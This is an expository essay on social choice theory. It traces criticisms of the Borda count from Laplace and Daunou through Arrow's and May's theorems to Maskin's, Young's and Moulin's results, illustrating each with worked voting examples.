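Laplace, who gave the best argument of the period for Borda's points, shared this worry. His method of averaging all the merits that fit an elector's ranking gives equal steps for any number of candidates. If *m* merits fall at random on a scale from 0 to 1, with every position equally likely, they cut the scale into *m* + 1 pieces. These pieces all have the same average length, 1/(*m* + 1), because if the scale is bent into a circle so that its ends meet, the join is just one more point, in no special position relative to the others. The candidate in last place therefore has an average merit of 1/(*m* + 1), the next has 2/(*m* + 1), and so on. With four candidates the averages are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which are in the same proportions as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

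The calculation assumes that each ballot reflects what the elector thinks. On an honest ABC ballot, B's average merit is two-thirds of A's. If the elector writes ACB to hurt B, B's figure falls to one-third of A's, and the sum of these figures no longer estimates what the electors think of B.

In the *Philosophical Essay*, Laplace wrote that Borda's method would be the best one if considerations other than merit did not often lead even honest electors to rank their favourite's strongest rivals last. He added that this gives a great advantage to candidates of mediocre merit, and that the institutions which had tried the method had given it up. In the 81-voter example, C gains this advantage when all 59 voters bury. Balinski and Laraki (2011) conclude that Laplace used his model only to deduce Borda's method and then rejected the method as evidently manipulable. His complaint about mediocre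 candidates seems the more serious one, because an elector who buries a rival to help a friend may end up with a colleague whom neither side wanted.

### Daunou's report

Napoleon Bonaparte had been elected to the Institute under Borda's count and served briefly as its president. In March 1800, by then First Consul of France, he asked for a review of the balloting system. Daunou carried out the review, presented his report in July 1801 and published it in 1803. He had recommended the count himself, but he now wrote that Borda's own memoir was enough to show that the method rests on "inaccurate, incomplete observations".

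One of Daunou's objections, much like De Grazia's in 1953, was that the points show the order in which an elector ranks the candidates but not how much he prefers one to another. Daunou was astonished that anyone could confuse the two. The objection doesn't affect Borda's second justification, which is based on pairwise votes, and Barnett thinks that Daunou misunderstood this part of the memoir.

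Daunou's main objection was that the result between two candidates changes with the number of their competitors and with the places that electors give those competitors. He held that a preference between two candidates is "a simple, constant, determined comparison, independent of all other relations", both in each elector's mind and in the general opinion. If the electorate prefers A to B, questions about other candidates should not reverse that preference.

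The Fribourg slides illustrate the point with 21 voters, of whom 13 prefer A to B and 8 prefer B to A. If there are no other candidates, A wins. The table adds a third candidate, C, whom all 21 voters consider worse than B:

| Ballots | A | B | C | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 ABC, 8 BAC | 55 | 50 | 21 | A |
| 13 ABC, 8 BCA | 47 | 50 | 29 | B |

The vote between A and B is 13 to 8 in both rows. Only the position of C on eight ballots differs, and it decides whether A or B wins. The same figures also illustrate the abuse that Daunou had observed. If the eight voters honestly rank the candidates BAC, A wins, but they can elect B by pretending to prefer C to A. The 13 voters who put A first, a majority of the 21, can prevent this only by ranking B last.

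Here Daunou went further than Condorcet, whose 81 voters are all honest. Condorcet had shown that the count can overrule a majority without anyone intending it. The Institute's elections gave members a reason to bring this about deliberately, and they could use the whole list of candidates to do it. A supporter of the count can still reply, as Dummett did, that C's position roughly indicates how strongly a voter prefers B to A, but this reply is much weaker once voters know that C's position will be interpreted that way.

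Sources also disagree about what the Institute did next. McLean says that in 1800, after Bonaparte intervened, it replaced Borda's count with a system devised by a commission that included Laplace, and that Daunou showed this system to be defective too. Barnett says that the Institute kept Borda's count for some types of election and used other methods for the rest. She connects this with Daunou's advice that different elections call for different methods. Both could be true if the Institute dropped the count for choosing members but kept it, or later brought it back, for less contested votes.

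### Daunou's own rule

Daunou had a rule of his own to propose. Barberà, Bossert and Suzumura (2021), in *Daunou’s Voting Rule and the Lexicographic Assignment of Priorities*, describe it as a sequence of steps:

1. If there is a Condorcet winner, elect that candidate.
2. If there is none, eliminate Condorcet losers.
3. Elect the plurality winner among the candidates who remain.

They present it as a way to reconcile majority principles that can conflict, by ranking the principles and using a lower one only when the higher ones do not settle the election. *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule* (Barberà and Bossert, 2025) compares this rule with Black's, which falls back on Borda's count instead of plurality.

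For the 81 voters, Daunou's rule elects A at the first step. Condorcet's second election with 60 voters has a majority cycle, so it has no Condorcet winner or loser. Daunou's rule then uses plurality, which elects A, while Borda's count, Black's rule and Condorcet's remedy all elect B.

The second step matters only when there are more than three candidates or when some comparisons are tied. If a fourth candidate, D, joins the same election, and 29 of the 60 voters put D first while the other 31 put D last, plurality elects D, the Condorcet loser. Daunou's rule removes D and then elects A, as before, so it avoids the fault Borda had found in plurality.

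It doesn't avoid the fault that Daunou found in Borda. The example with 60 voters, without D, shows this if we add a candidate E who is very like A. Twelve of A's 23 supporters rank A first and E second, the other eleven rank E first and A second, and everyone else ranks E just below A. The majorities among A, B and C are unchanged, and E beats B but loses to A and C, so there is still no Condorcet winner or loser. In the plurality vote, A now has 12 first places, E 11, B 19 and C 18, so B wins, although A still beats B by 33 to 27.

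By Daunou's own standard, this is an error, since a third candidate has reversed the result between A and B. The rule makes such errors less often than plurality does, because it uses plurality only when there is no Condorcet winner. But in those elections it allows the vote-splitting that Borda had complained of. Only first places count in the third step, which removes one reason for burying, since a voter gains nothing there by moving a rival from second to last. A voter can still bury a Condorcet winner to create a cycle and force the plurality vote. In the example with 81 voters, 20 of the BAC voters could do this by writing BCA, and B would then win with 39 first places to A's 31.

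## Arrow's theorem and the influence of third candidates

Few mathematicians took up the French work on elections after Daunou's report, and some later ones had to rediscover its main results. Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote the Alice books as Lewis Carroll, printed three pamphlets on voting between 1873 and 1876 for his college, Christ Church. He first favoured a points method much like Borda's and then pairwise comparison. By 1876 he was writing about majority cycles, apparently without having read Borda or Condorcet. A rule now named after him elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring names on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner. In Condorcet's second election with 60 voters, B needs four swaps, A six and C 13, so Dodgson's rule elects B, as Condorcet's own remedy does.

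Duncan Black also rediscovered the cycle independently, in the 1940s, while studying how committees decide. His 1958 book reprinted Dodgson's pamphlets and explained Borda and Condorcet to English-speaking economists. By then the American economist Kenneth Arrow had published the impossibility theorem that became the starting point of modern social choice theory, first in a 1950 article and then in a 1951 book. Arrow's book traced the majority cycle to Nanson, although Condorcet had described it a century earlier.

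### Majority rule for two candidates

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only voting rule for two candidates that satisfies three requirements. Anonymity means the result stays the same if voters exchange ballots. Neutrality means that swapping the two candidates on every ballot also swaps them in the result. Positive responsiveness means that if a voter switches from B to A, A does no worse than before, and wins if A and B were tied.

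Suppose three of five voters prefer A and two prefer B, but a rule that satisfies the requirements does not make A the sole winner. If one of A's supporters switches to B, positive responsiveness makes B the sole winner. But this is the original election with the names exchanged, so by anonymity and neutrality B cannot be the sole winner. This is a contradiction, so A must be the sole winner of the original election. The same argument works for a larger lead if enough voters switch to reverse the totals.

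Maskin points out that nearly all common voting rules, including plurality, runoffs and the Borda count, reduce to majority rule when there are two candidates. These rules can disagree only when there are three or more candidates.

### Three voters and three questions

The obvious extension is to apply majority rule to every pair. With one ABC, one BCA and one CAB ballot, this gives a cycle:

| Question | ABC voter | BCA voter | CAB voter | Majority |
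|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A above B? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Is B above C? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Is C above A? | no | yes | yes | yes |

A column with three yeses or three noes represents a cycle. Each voter's column has at least one yes and one no, but the majority's column has three yeses, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives ("independence" for short) requires a rule to rank each pair of candidates using only how voters rank those two. If the rule is also anonymous, neutral and positively responsive, May's theorem implies that it must follow the majority on every pair. Majority preferences can form a cycle, so no rule that satisfies these four requirements can rank the candidates on every profile.

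### Arrow's theorem

Arrow reached a similar conclusion from much weaker requirements, which also allow rules that give some voters more weight or favour some candidates. His theorem is about rules that turn a profile into a social ranking of all the candidates, possibly with ties. It has four conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a social ranking for every possible profile.
- **Pareto principle:** if every voter ranks A above B, the social ranking does too.
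- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if each voter ranks A and B in the same order in two profiles, the two social rankings also agree on A and B.
- **Nondictatorship:** there is no voter whose preference for one candidate over another always prevails, whatever the other voters want.

With at least three candidates and at least two voters, no rule satisfies all four.

One standard proof assumes the first three conditions and identifies decisive groups of voters. A group is decisive if the social ranking places one candidate above another whenever all the group's members do.

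1. **Power over one pair extends to every pair.** Suppose a group can get A ranked above B when everyone else prefers B to A. Let the group vote ABC and let everyone else rank B above both A and C. The social ranking puts A above B because of the group, and B above C because all the voters agree. It must then put A above C. The other voters can rank A and C in either order, so by independence the group can always get A ranked above C. Similar steps extend its power to every other pair, which makes it decisive.
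2. **A decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group.** Split the group into two parts. The first votes ABC, the second votes CAB, and everyone outside the group votes BCA. The whole group prefers A to B, so the social ranking puts A above B. If it also puts A above C, the first part has prevailed against everyone else, and by step 1 it is decisive. Otherwise C is at least level with A and therefore above B. Only the second part prefers C to B, so that part is decisive.
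3. **The last decisive group has one member.** By the Pareto principle, the whole electorate is decisive. Repeating step 2 reduces it to a single voter, who is a dictator.

With three voters and a decisive group of two, the ballots in step 2 are exactly ABC, BCA and CAB. The rule must break the cycle somewhere, and wherever it does, one voter prevails over the other two. Independence then extends this voter's power from one profile to all others.

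### Deriving the theorem from the cycle

One can also prove Arrow's theorem by letting the rule return cycles, as Livson and Prokopenko (2025) do in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*. They write profiles as tables like the one above, with a third symbol for ties, and show that any rule satisfying the Pareto principle, independence and nondictatorship returns a cycle on some profile. They credit D'Antoni with the proof for rankings without ties. Their own proof also shows that some profile produces a cycle through all the candidates, however many there are. This is stronger, because a cycle among three of ten candidates could still leave a fourth who beats everyone.

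Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026), in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, represent the cycle geometrically. For three candidates, the six possible preferences between two candidates correspond to the corners of an octahedron, with contradictory preferences, such as "A over B" and "B over A", at opposite corners. Each of the eight faces combines three preferences, one for each pair of candidates. Six faces are rankings, and the other two, which are opposite each other, are the two possible cycles. Removing the two cycles leaves the six rankings in a ring.

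If preferences have to be transitive, either cycle implies the other. For example, "A over B" and "B over C" imply "A over C", which belongs to the reverse cycle. Livson and colleagues therefore treat the two cycles as a single contradiction and join the two edges of the ring. The edges run in opposite directions, so joining them requires a twist and produces a Klein bottle, a closed surface on which one cannot consistently tell clockwise from anticlockwise.

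They restate Arrow's theorem using surfaces of this kind, called non-orientable surfaces. A rule that satisfies the Pareto principle and independence has no dictator exactly when the surface for its possible results is non-orientable. But they assign non-orientable surfaces only to rules that sometimes return a cycle, so the proof still relies on the earlier result about cycles. They describe their version as a reformulation, not an independent proof.

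### From one rule to every rule

Borda's example with 21 voters shows a flaw in plurality but not in the Borda count, which Condorcet criticized using a separate example with 81 voters. After each example, someone could hope to invent a rule that avoided the problem. Arrow's theorem also covers rules that nobody has invented yet. Its proof still uses an invented election, but the election varies with the rule, since the ballots in step 2 depend on which group is decisive.

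The theorem also weakens the old objection that a third candidate can affect how a rule ranks two others. Condorcet objected that under the Borda count, how voters ranked Jack decided between Peter and Paul, and Daunou made much the same objection. But Condorcet's own remedy also violates independence. In his second election with 60 voters, his remedy ranks the candidates B, C, A. If every voter moved C to last place and left A and B in the same order, A would beat B by 33 votes to 27 and come first. Every rule that satisfies Arrow's other conditions has some profile like this, so one such profile is not enough to show that a rule is worse than its rivals.

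A supporter of pairwise majorities can instead give up unrestricted domain. Black showed in 1948 that majorities cannot form a cycle if the candidates can be placed on a line, such as left to right, and each voter likes them less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. With three candidates, no voter then ranks the middle one last. The ballots ABC, BCA and CAB do not fit any such line, because each candidate is last on one of them. A voting rule still has to work for electorates whose ballots do not fit a line.

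Most rules in use give up independence, so much depends on how valuable it is.

### Split votes and added candidates

Maskin argues for independence with an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries, many of which used plurality.

| Share of voters | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |
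| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |

In the second profile, Kasich has 60% of the first places and wins under almost any rule. In the first, Trump wins under plurality with 40%, because Rubio takes 25% of the first places from Kasich. Every voter ranks Kasich and Trump in the same order in both profiles, so a rule that satisfies independence and elects Kasich in the second must also rank him above Trump in the first.

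Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, gives two practical reasons for wanting independence. Without it, people can manipulate a vote by adding options. Independence also lets an electorate choose among the options it has without considering how it would rank every other conceivable option.

Strictly, Arrow's condition applies only when the ballots change and the candidates stay the same. To extend it to candidates who enter or withdraw, Maskin treats a candidate who does not run as one whom every voter ranks last. This is an extra assumption, but a reasonable one for the rules discussed here.

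### What a third candidate may reveal

The argument against independence is that it discards useful information. Maskin gives an example in which the Borda count reverses the order of A and B but nobody splits a vote. For 100 voters, with 3, 2 and 1 points, the totals are:

| Ballots | A | B | C | Borda ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 ACB, 55 BAC | 245 | 210 | 145 | A, B, C |
| 45 ABC, 55 BAC | 245 | 255 | 100 | B, A, C |

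No voter ranks C first in either row, so C takes no first places from A or B. But 45 voters rank C between A and B in the first row and below both in the second. Like Dummett, Maskin takes this as a sign that these voters prefer A to B more strongly in the first row.

He makes the idea precise by imagining an observer who knows nothing that distinguishes the candidates. Suppose a voter's satisfaction with the three candidates takes a high, a middle and a low value. If the voter ranks C between A and B, the difference between A and B is the high value minus the low one. If the voter ranks C above or below both, it is the difference between two neighbouring values. The observer has no reason to expect the three values to differ between these cases, so the expected difference between A and B is larger when C is in between. If the values fall at random on a scale from 0 to 1, with every position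 equally likely, the average difference is 1/2 when C is in between and 1/4 otherwise.

This argument is strongest when people choose a rule before they know who the candidates will be, which is how Maskin justifies his assumption. It is much weaker once they know, especially if two candidates are nearly identical.

Asking voters how strongly they feel would avoid the guesswork, and Arrow's theorem does not apply to ballots with grades. Maskin replies that one can test a claimed ranking by offering the voter a choice, but he knows of no similar test for strength of feeling. Choices between lotteries measure attitudes to risk, which he considers different. Grades also give voters a reason to exaggerate even when there are only two candidates, unlike majority rule with rankings.

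### Young's local independence

Since full independence cannot be achieved, Young requires it only for candidates in consecutive places in the social ranking, a condition he calls local independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the ranking is ABCDEF, for example, then A, B and C must stay in this order when one ignores D, E and F. The same applies to any other group of consecutive candidates.

Kemeny's rule satisfies local independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires neighbouring candidates in the ranking to keep their order when the other candidates are removed. The rule picks the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise judgements by voters. Rearranging three neighbouring candidates changes only how well the ranking agrees with judgements comparing those three with each other. If another order of the three agreed with more of these judgements, so would the whole ranking,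 and the rule would already have chosen it.

Young illustrates how Kemeny's rule differs from the Borda count with an example of 100 voters and six options. A, B and C are serious options, and political strategists have added D, E and F to influence the result. A beats B by 51 to 49 and C by 54 to 46, B beats C by 68 to 32, and all three beat each of the added options. The Borda order is B, A, C without the added options, but including them reverses it, so that C, A and B take the first three places in that order. Kemeny's rule ranks A first, B second and C third in both cases.

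Kemeny's rule is the only ranking rule that satisfies local independence together with anonymity, neutrality, the Pareto principle and reinforcement. Reinforcement here means that if two separate groups arrive at the same full ranking, so does the merged group.

Even when a rule satisfies local independence, some third candidates can still change the winner. In Condorcet's second election with 60 voters, Kemeny's rule gives the ranking B, C, A, but if C withdraws, A overtakes B. Local independence does not prevent this because A and B are not neighbours in the ranking. Under Kemeny's rule, weak candidates at the bottom of the ranking do not affect who wins, but a candidate in the middle can.

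### Maskin's modified independence

Maskin relaxes independence differently. His version requires two profiles to give the same social order of A and B only if each voter ranks A and B in the same order in both profiles, with the same number of candidates between them. The Borda count satisfies this condition because the gap between A's and B's points on a ballot depends only on their order and the number of candidates between them.

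Plurality still fails, because none of the voters who change their ballots in the Trump example puts Rubio between Kasich and Trump. A runoff fails if the 25% and 35% groups swap sizes. In the first profile, Trump and Rubio then reach the second round and Trump wins. In the second profile, Kasich wins outright.

Maskin's theorem, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in February 2025, gives conditions that only the Borda count satisfies. They are unrestricted domain, modified independence, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness, continuity and a condition called ranking consistency. Continuity means that a profile on the border between a win for A and a win for B must be a tie. Ranking consistency means that if separate groups of voters produce the same social ranking, without ties, the candidate at the top also comes first when the groups merge. The theorem assumes that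 no voter ranks two candidates equally, and that there are so many voters that only the proportion with each ranking matters.

The three-voter profile ABC, BCA and CAB is central to the proof. Suppose an anonymous and neutral rule put A above B on these ballots. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three ballots, so the rule would also have to put B above C and, by repeating the renaming, C above A. This is a cycle, so A and B must tie.

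Suppose a large electorate uses only these three ballots, in any proportions. The ABC and CAB voters rank A one place above B, while the BCA voters rank B two places above A. Under modified independence, the result between A and B depends only on the share of BCA voters. A and B tie when this share is one-third, so by positive responsiveness A is ahead when it is smaller and B when it is larger. One BCA voter therefore balances two of the others, as in the Borda count. Maskin's conditions together imply this weighting, although none of them directly specifies how to weigh one voter's preference against another's.

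Arrow's original independence condition has the same effect on these three ballots, because the order of A and B determines how many candidates are between them. This does not contradict May's theorem, which supports majority rule for every pair. The argument for the theorem exchanges A and B, which turns ABC into BAC, and BAC is not one of the three ballots.

### Are the extra conditions necessary?

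Ranking consistency and continuity are less familiar than Maskin's other conditions, and his result may depend heavily on them. With three candidates, ranking consistency is necessary. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) constructs rules other than Borda's that satisfy modified independence, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and the Pareto principle.

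One of Gendler's rules, which Maskin quotes as a formula, amounts to a Borda count with slightly unequal weights. It divides the ballots into two groups, one with ABC, BCA and CAB and the other with ACB, BAC and CBA. Each ballot's weight is 6 plus its group's share of the electorate. Suppose there are one ACB, two ABC and two BCA ballots. The Borda count gives A and B 11 points each. Under Gendler's rule, the ACB ballot has weight 6.2 and the others 6.8, so B wins. Such weights are hard to justify, but the rule shows that modified independence alone does not lead to the Borda count.

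With four or more candidates, these alternatives disappear. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves that unrestricted domain, modified independence, anonymity and neutrality leave only three rules for any finite electorate: the Borda count, the reversed Borda count, and a permanent tie. The Pareto principle then excludes the last two. This makes the case for the Borda count stronger than Maskin's theorem suggests, because Gendler's proof needs neither ranking consistency nor an infinite electorate. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, also extend Maskin's result to finite electorates, replacing continuity with a requirement that the rule not be too sensitive to small changes in voters' preferences.

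Modified independence is therefore the condition most open to dispute. Maskin says it rules out spoilers, but he defines a spoiler as a candidate who reverses the order of two others by moving from the bottom of some ballots to the top. In Condorcet's election with 81 voters, Jack is not a spoiler in this sense, because he affects the result only through the ballots that put him in the middle. Anyone who thinks Jack spoiled the election for Peter will find Maskin's definition too narrow.

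*An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) adds a broader restriction on spoilers, called near immunity to spoilers, to a list of requirements based on May's, and derives the Minimax rule. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest, which with three candidates is Condorcet's remedy. The Borda count satisfies every requirement on the list except near immunity to spoilers.

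## Two failures shared by rules that elect the pairwise winner

Arrow's theorem assumes a fixed set of voters. Two later results consider voters who join, leave or merge with another electorate, and they show that every Condorcet-consistent rule fails in two ways. It sometimes violates reinforcement, meaning that two electorates can choose the same winner separately but a different one when merged. With four or more candidates, a voter can also sometimes get a better result by staying home.

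### The 81 ballots turned against Condorcet

Reinforcement requires that if two electorates share any winners, merging them elects exactly those shared winners. If A and B tie in one district and B alone wins the other, B alone must win overall. Condorcet invented his 81 ballots to attack Borda's point system, but the same ballots can be used to prove that no rule treating all voters alike and all candidates alike can both satisfy reinforcement and always elect the Condorcet winner. The proof divides the voters into the balanced cycles that Saari wanted to cancel and the remaining 48 voters.

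| Ranking | Balanced cycles | The rest | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| ACB | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BAC | 1 | 28 | 29 |
| BCA | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| CAB | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| CBA | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 33 | 48 | 81 |

With the 33 voters alone, renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same set of ballots, as in the proof of Maskin's theorem. A rule that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally must therefore elect all three.

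Among the other 48 voters, B beats A by 28 to 20 and C by 48 to 0, so a Condorcet-consistent rule elects B alone. B is the only winner the two groups share, so reinforcement requires B to be the sole winner among all 81 voters. But A is the Condorcet winner of the full election, so the rule has to elect A.

Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, prove the same result with a much smaller electorate of five voters. They also give a nine-voter proof, due to Keyvan Kardel, that does not assume equal treatment of voters or candidates. Suppose two voters cast the ballot ABC, two cast BCA and two cast CAB. We can call the winner A. Three more voters then join, two with the ballot ACB and one with CAB. On their own they would elect A, who beats C by 2 to 1 and B by 3 to 0. By reinforcement A should win among all nine, but C now beats both A and B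 by 5 to 4.

At a conference in 2022, the economist Hervé Moulin asked for the smallest number of voters that makes the conflict unavoidable, since the proof he knew needed 13. The answer is eight. The computer proof for eight voters uses hundreds of profiles. For seven or fewer voters and three candidates, Brandt, Dong and Peters constructed an artificial rule that satisfies both requirements.

### Young's axioms for points

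Scoring rules satisfy reinforcement because when two electorates merge, each candidate's points from the two are added together. A candidate with the highest total in both electorates therefore has the highest total in the merged one, and anyone who trailed that candidate in either electorate finishes behind them.

Young proved in 1975 that only scoring rules satisfy reinforcement, anonymity, neutrality and continuity together. Anonymity means treating voters equally, and neutrality means treating candidates equally. Continuity here means that if one electorate is copied enough times, adding a fixed group of voters can break ties among its winners but cannot make anyone else win. Without continuity, rules that use a second set of points to break ties left by the first also qualify. Young's definition of a scoring rule is broader than usual and includes rules that give more points to lower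 places, or the same points to every place.

So any rule that satisfies reinforcement and these other conditions must be a scoring rule. No scoring rule always elects the Condorcet winner, even with only three candidates and five voters. With two ABC ballots and one each of BAC, BCA and CAB, A beats both rivals by 3 to 2. But A and B each have two first places, two second places and one last place, so they tie under every scoring rule. Brandt (2025) notes in *Voting Among Three Candidates* that with three candidates and at most four voters, points of 3, 1 and 0 always elect the Condorcet winner.

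In 1974 Young had already characterised the Borda count itself, as the only rule that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement and two further conditions:

- **Faithfulness:** if there is only one voter, that voter's first choice wins.
- **Cancellation:** if every pairwise comparison is a tie, all the candidates tie.

Cancellation and reinforcement together imply that the winners depend only on the pairwise margins. Suppose two electorates, P and Q, have the same margin in every comparison. Let R be a third group that casts the reverse of every ballot in P. P and R together tie every comparison, and so do Q and R, because Q has the same margins as P. By cancellation, each of these combined groups produces a complete tie among the candidates. If all three groups are merged, reinforcement gives the same winners as Q, because P and R add only a complete tie, and the same winners as P, because Q and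 R add only a complete tie. P and Q must therefore elect the same candidates.

Plurality fails cancellation. One ABC ballot and one CBA ballot tie every pairwise comparison, so cancellation requires a three-way tie, but plurality elects only A and C. Faithfulness is needed to exclude two rules that satisfy the other three conditions. One elects the candidates with the lowest Borda score, and the other always declares all candidates tied.

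Kemeny's rule satisfies neutrality, faithfulness and cancellation, and so does Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. A supporter of either rule therefore has to give up only one of Young's four conditions, reinforcement. I think this is the clearest statement of what separates the two camps, because people can accept it without first agreeing that a balanced cycle should cancel.

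### Reinforcement for rankings

*A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (Young and Levenglick, 1977) keeps both pairwise majorities and a version of reinforcement that applies to whole rankings instead of winners. Under this version, if two electorates share some winning rankings, exactly those rankings must win when the electorates merge.

Kemeny's rule satisfies this for the same reason that scoring rules satisfy the original requirement. Each ranking's score is the number of pairwise judgements that agree with it, and these scores add up when electorates merge. For Condorcet's 81 voters, they are:

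| Ranking | Balanced cycles (33 voters) | The rest (48 voters) | All 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 54 | 116 | 170 |
| BAC | 45 | 124 | 169 |
| BCA | 54 | 76 | 130 |
| ACB | 45 | 68 | 113 |
| CAB | 54 | 20 | 74 |
| CBA | 45 | 28 | 73 |

The 33 voters produce a tie between ABC, BCA and CAB, while the other 48 choose BAC. B tops a winning ranking in both groups, but no ranking wins in both, so the requirement doesn't apply and the full electorate can choose ABC.

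Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny's rule is the only neutral ranking rule that satisfies both this form of reinforcement and a Condorcet condition for rankings. The condition forbids a winning ranking from placing a candidate immediately above someone who beats them head-to-head. It also requires that if two adjacent candidates in a winning ranking tie head-to-head, swapping them must give another winning ranking.

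This helps an assembly that needs a full ranking, but not one that needs only a winner. Suppose two districts vote as follows.

| | First district | Second district | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots | 5 ABC, 4 BCA, 2 CAB | 6 ACB, 5 CBA, 5 BAC | 27 voters |
| A against B | 7 to 4 | 6 to 10 | 13 to 14 |
| B against C | 9 to 2 | 5 to 11 | 14 to 13 |
| C against A | 6 to 5 | 5 to 11 | 11 to 16 |
| Kemeny ranking | ABC | ACB | BAC |

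A wins both districts, but B is the Condorcet winner when the districts are merged. The districts' Kemeny rankings differ below first place, so Young and Levenglick's requirement again does not constrain the merged result.

A defender of the pairwise rule can reply that both of A's victories were weak. Each district has a majority cycle, so electing A overruled a majority that preferred C in the first district and B in the second. The cycles run in opposite directions and disappear when the districts merge, so the combined ballots are better evidence than two district results that happen to agree. I think this is a good answer for these 27 voters, but it works less well for Kardel's nine, where the three newcomers have no cycle and A is their clear winner, yet adding them makes A lose.

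### When voting makes the result worse

Kardel's example is close to another problem, the no-show paradox, in which a single voter who casts an honest ballot gets a result they like less than if they had not voted. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams described this paradox in 1983 for instant-runoff voting. A rule that never produces it satisfies the participation criterion.

Scoring rules satisfy participation if they break ties by a fixed order of the candidates. A new ballot never gives a candidate more points than one ranked higher on it, so only a candidate the new voter prefers to the previous winner can overtake that winner. Participation and reinforcement are still separate requirements, since Moulin's *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox* (1988) gives rules that satisfy each without the other.

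Moulin's main theorem is about rules that always choose a single winner. Some Condorcet-consistent rules of this kind satisfy participation when there are three candidates or fewer, but none do when there are four or more candidates and at least 25 voters.

Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) show in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* that a committee of four using Kemeny's rule can run into the paradox. The members vote ADCB, BADC, CBAD and DCBA. Each candidate is first on one ballot and last on another, and all four tie. Suppose the tie-break chooses D, whom the CBAD voter ranks last. If that voter had stayed home, the other three ballots would have given the ranking ADCB, and A, the voter's third choice, would have won. No tie-break avoids this, because whichever candidate it chooses, the member who ranks that candidate last would have done better by staying home.

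### Moulin's lemma

The theorem covers every Condorcet-consistent rule, so its proof cannot assume any particular way of resolving majority cycles. The proof starts with a lemma that if Y beats X by a larger margin than anyone beats Y, then X cannot win under a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation.

Condorcet's second election, with 60 voters, illustrates it. B beats C by 42 to 18, a margin of 24, and B's only defeat is to A by 33 to 27, a margin of 6. Suppose the rule elected C, and seven more voters then arrived with the ballot CBA. They all rank C first, so C would have to keep winning, since otherwise one of them would have done better by staying home. But B now beats A by 34 to 33 and C by 42 to 25, so B is the Condorcet winner and must be elected. The rule therefore could not have elected C in the original election.

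Holliday's *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria* (2026) gives a general proof along these lines, following Moulin and Joaquín Pérez. Let *k* be the margin of Y's worst defeat, or zero if Y has only ties and wins. (If Y beats everyone, Y is already the Condorcet winner.) Add *k* + 1 voters who rank X first and Y second. Y gains *k* + 1 votes on every candidate except X, enough to beat them all. Y's lead over X was larger than *k*, and because the margins in a profile are either all even or all odd, it was at least *k* + 2. Y therefore still beats X after the lead shrinks by *k* + 1.

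In the 60-voter election, the lemma excludes C but not A or B. It never excludes every candidate, because it never excludes the Minimax winner. To reach a contradiction, one also has to consider voters who rank the winner second or third.

### A proof with twelve voters

Brandt, Geist and Peters found a proof of Moulin's theorem that needs no more than twelve voters. Their steps work with the following ten voters as a starting point:

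| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | ABDC |
| 3 | BDCA |
| 3 | CABD |
| 2 | DCAB |

Suppose a Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies participation and elects A or B. If two voters with the ballot ABCD join, A or B must still win, because otherwise those voters would have got a better result by not voting.

1. **If A now wins,** let two BDCA voters leave and one ACDB voter join. A must still win, because the voters who left rank A last and the newcomer ranks A first. But C beats each of the others by 6 to 5.
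2. **If B now wins,** let one DCAB voter and two CABD voters leave. The first ranks B last, and the other two prefer B to everyone except C and A. If C or A won after they left, they would have gained by staying home. The winner is therefore B or D.
   - If it is B, let two BACD voters join. B must still win, but A beats B and C by 6 to 5 and D by 7 to 4.
   - If it is D, let one ABCD voter leave and three DCBA voters join. D must still win, but B beats A and C by 6 to 5 and D by 7 to 4.

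Each case ends with a Condorcet winner whom the rule cannot elect without violating participation, so the rule cannot elect A or B at the start. Swapping A with D and B with C on every ballot gives the same ten ballots, so the same argument excludes D and C, and no possible winner is left.

Adding candidates doesn't help a rule that elects the pairwise winner avoid cases where a voter would do better by staying home. If a rule did avoid them, candidates added at the bottom of every ballot could never win. With only one voter, that voter's first choice wins. If a later voter's ballot changed the winner to one of the added candidates, that later voter would have done better by staying home. The rule would therefore still have to choose among the original candidates.

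### From 25 voters to twelve

Moulin's original proof needed 25 voters, and Kardel reduced this to 21 in 2014. Brandt, Geist and Peters reached 12 with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. They could not list every profile, so they first searched only for rules that depend on the pairwise margins. Such a rule had to choose one winner for each set of margins, elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, and never make the result worse for someone because they voted. Expressing these conditions for 15 voters took about two billion clauses. They then used the contradictions the solver found to develop a proof for all rules.

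With four candidates and at most eleven voters, the solver found a rule that satisfies both requirements, so the conflict begins at exactly twelve voters. The rule is a look-up table that lists a winner for each of 1,204,215 possible sets of margins. It elects a Minimax winner in 99.8% of the entries, but no simple formula describes it, and a committee would have trouble explaining the result to a losing candidate.

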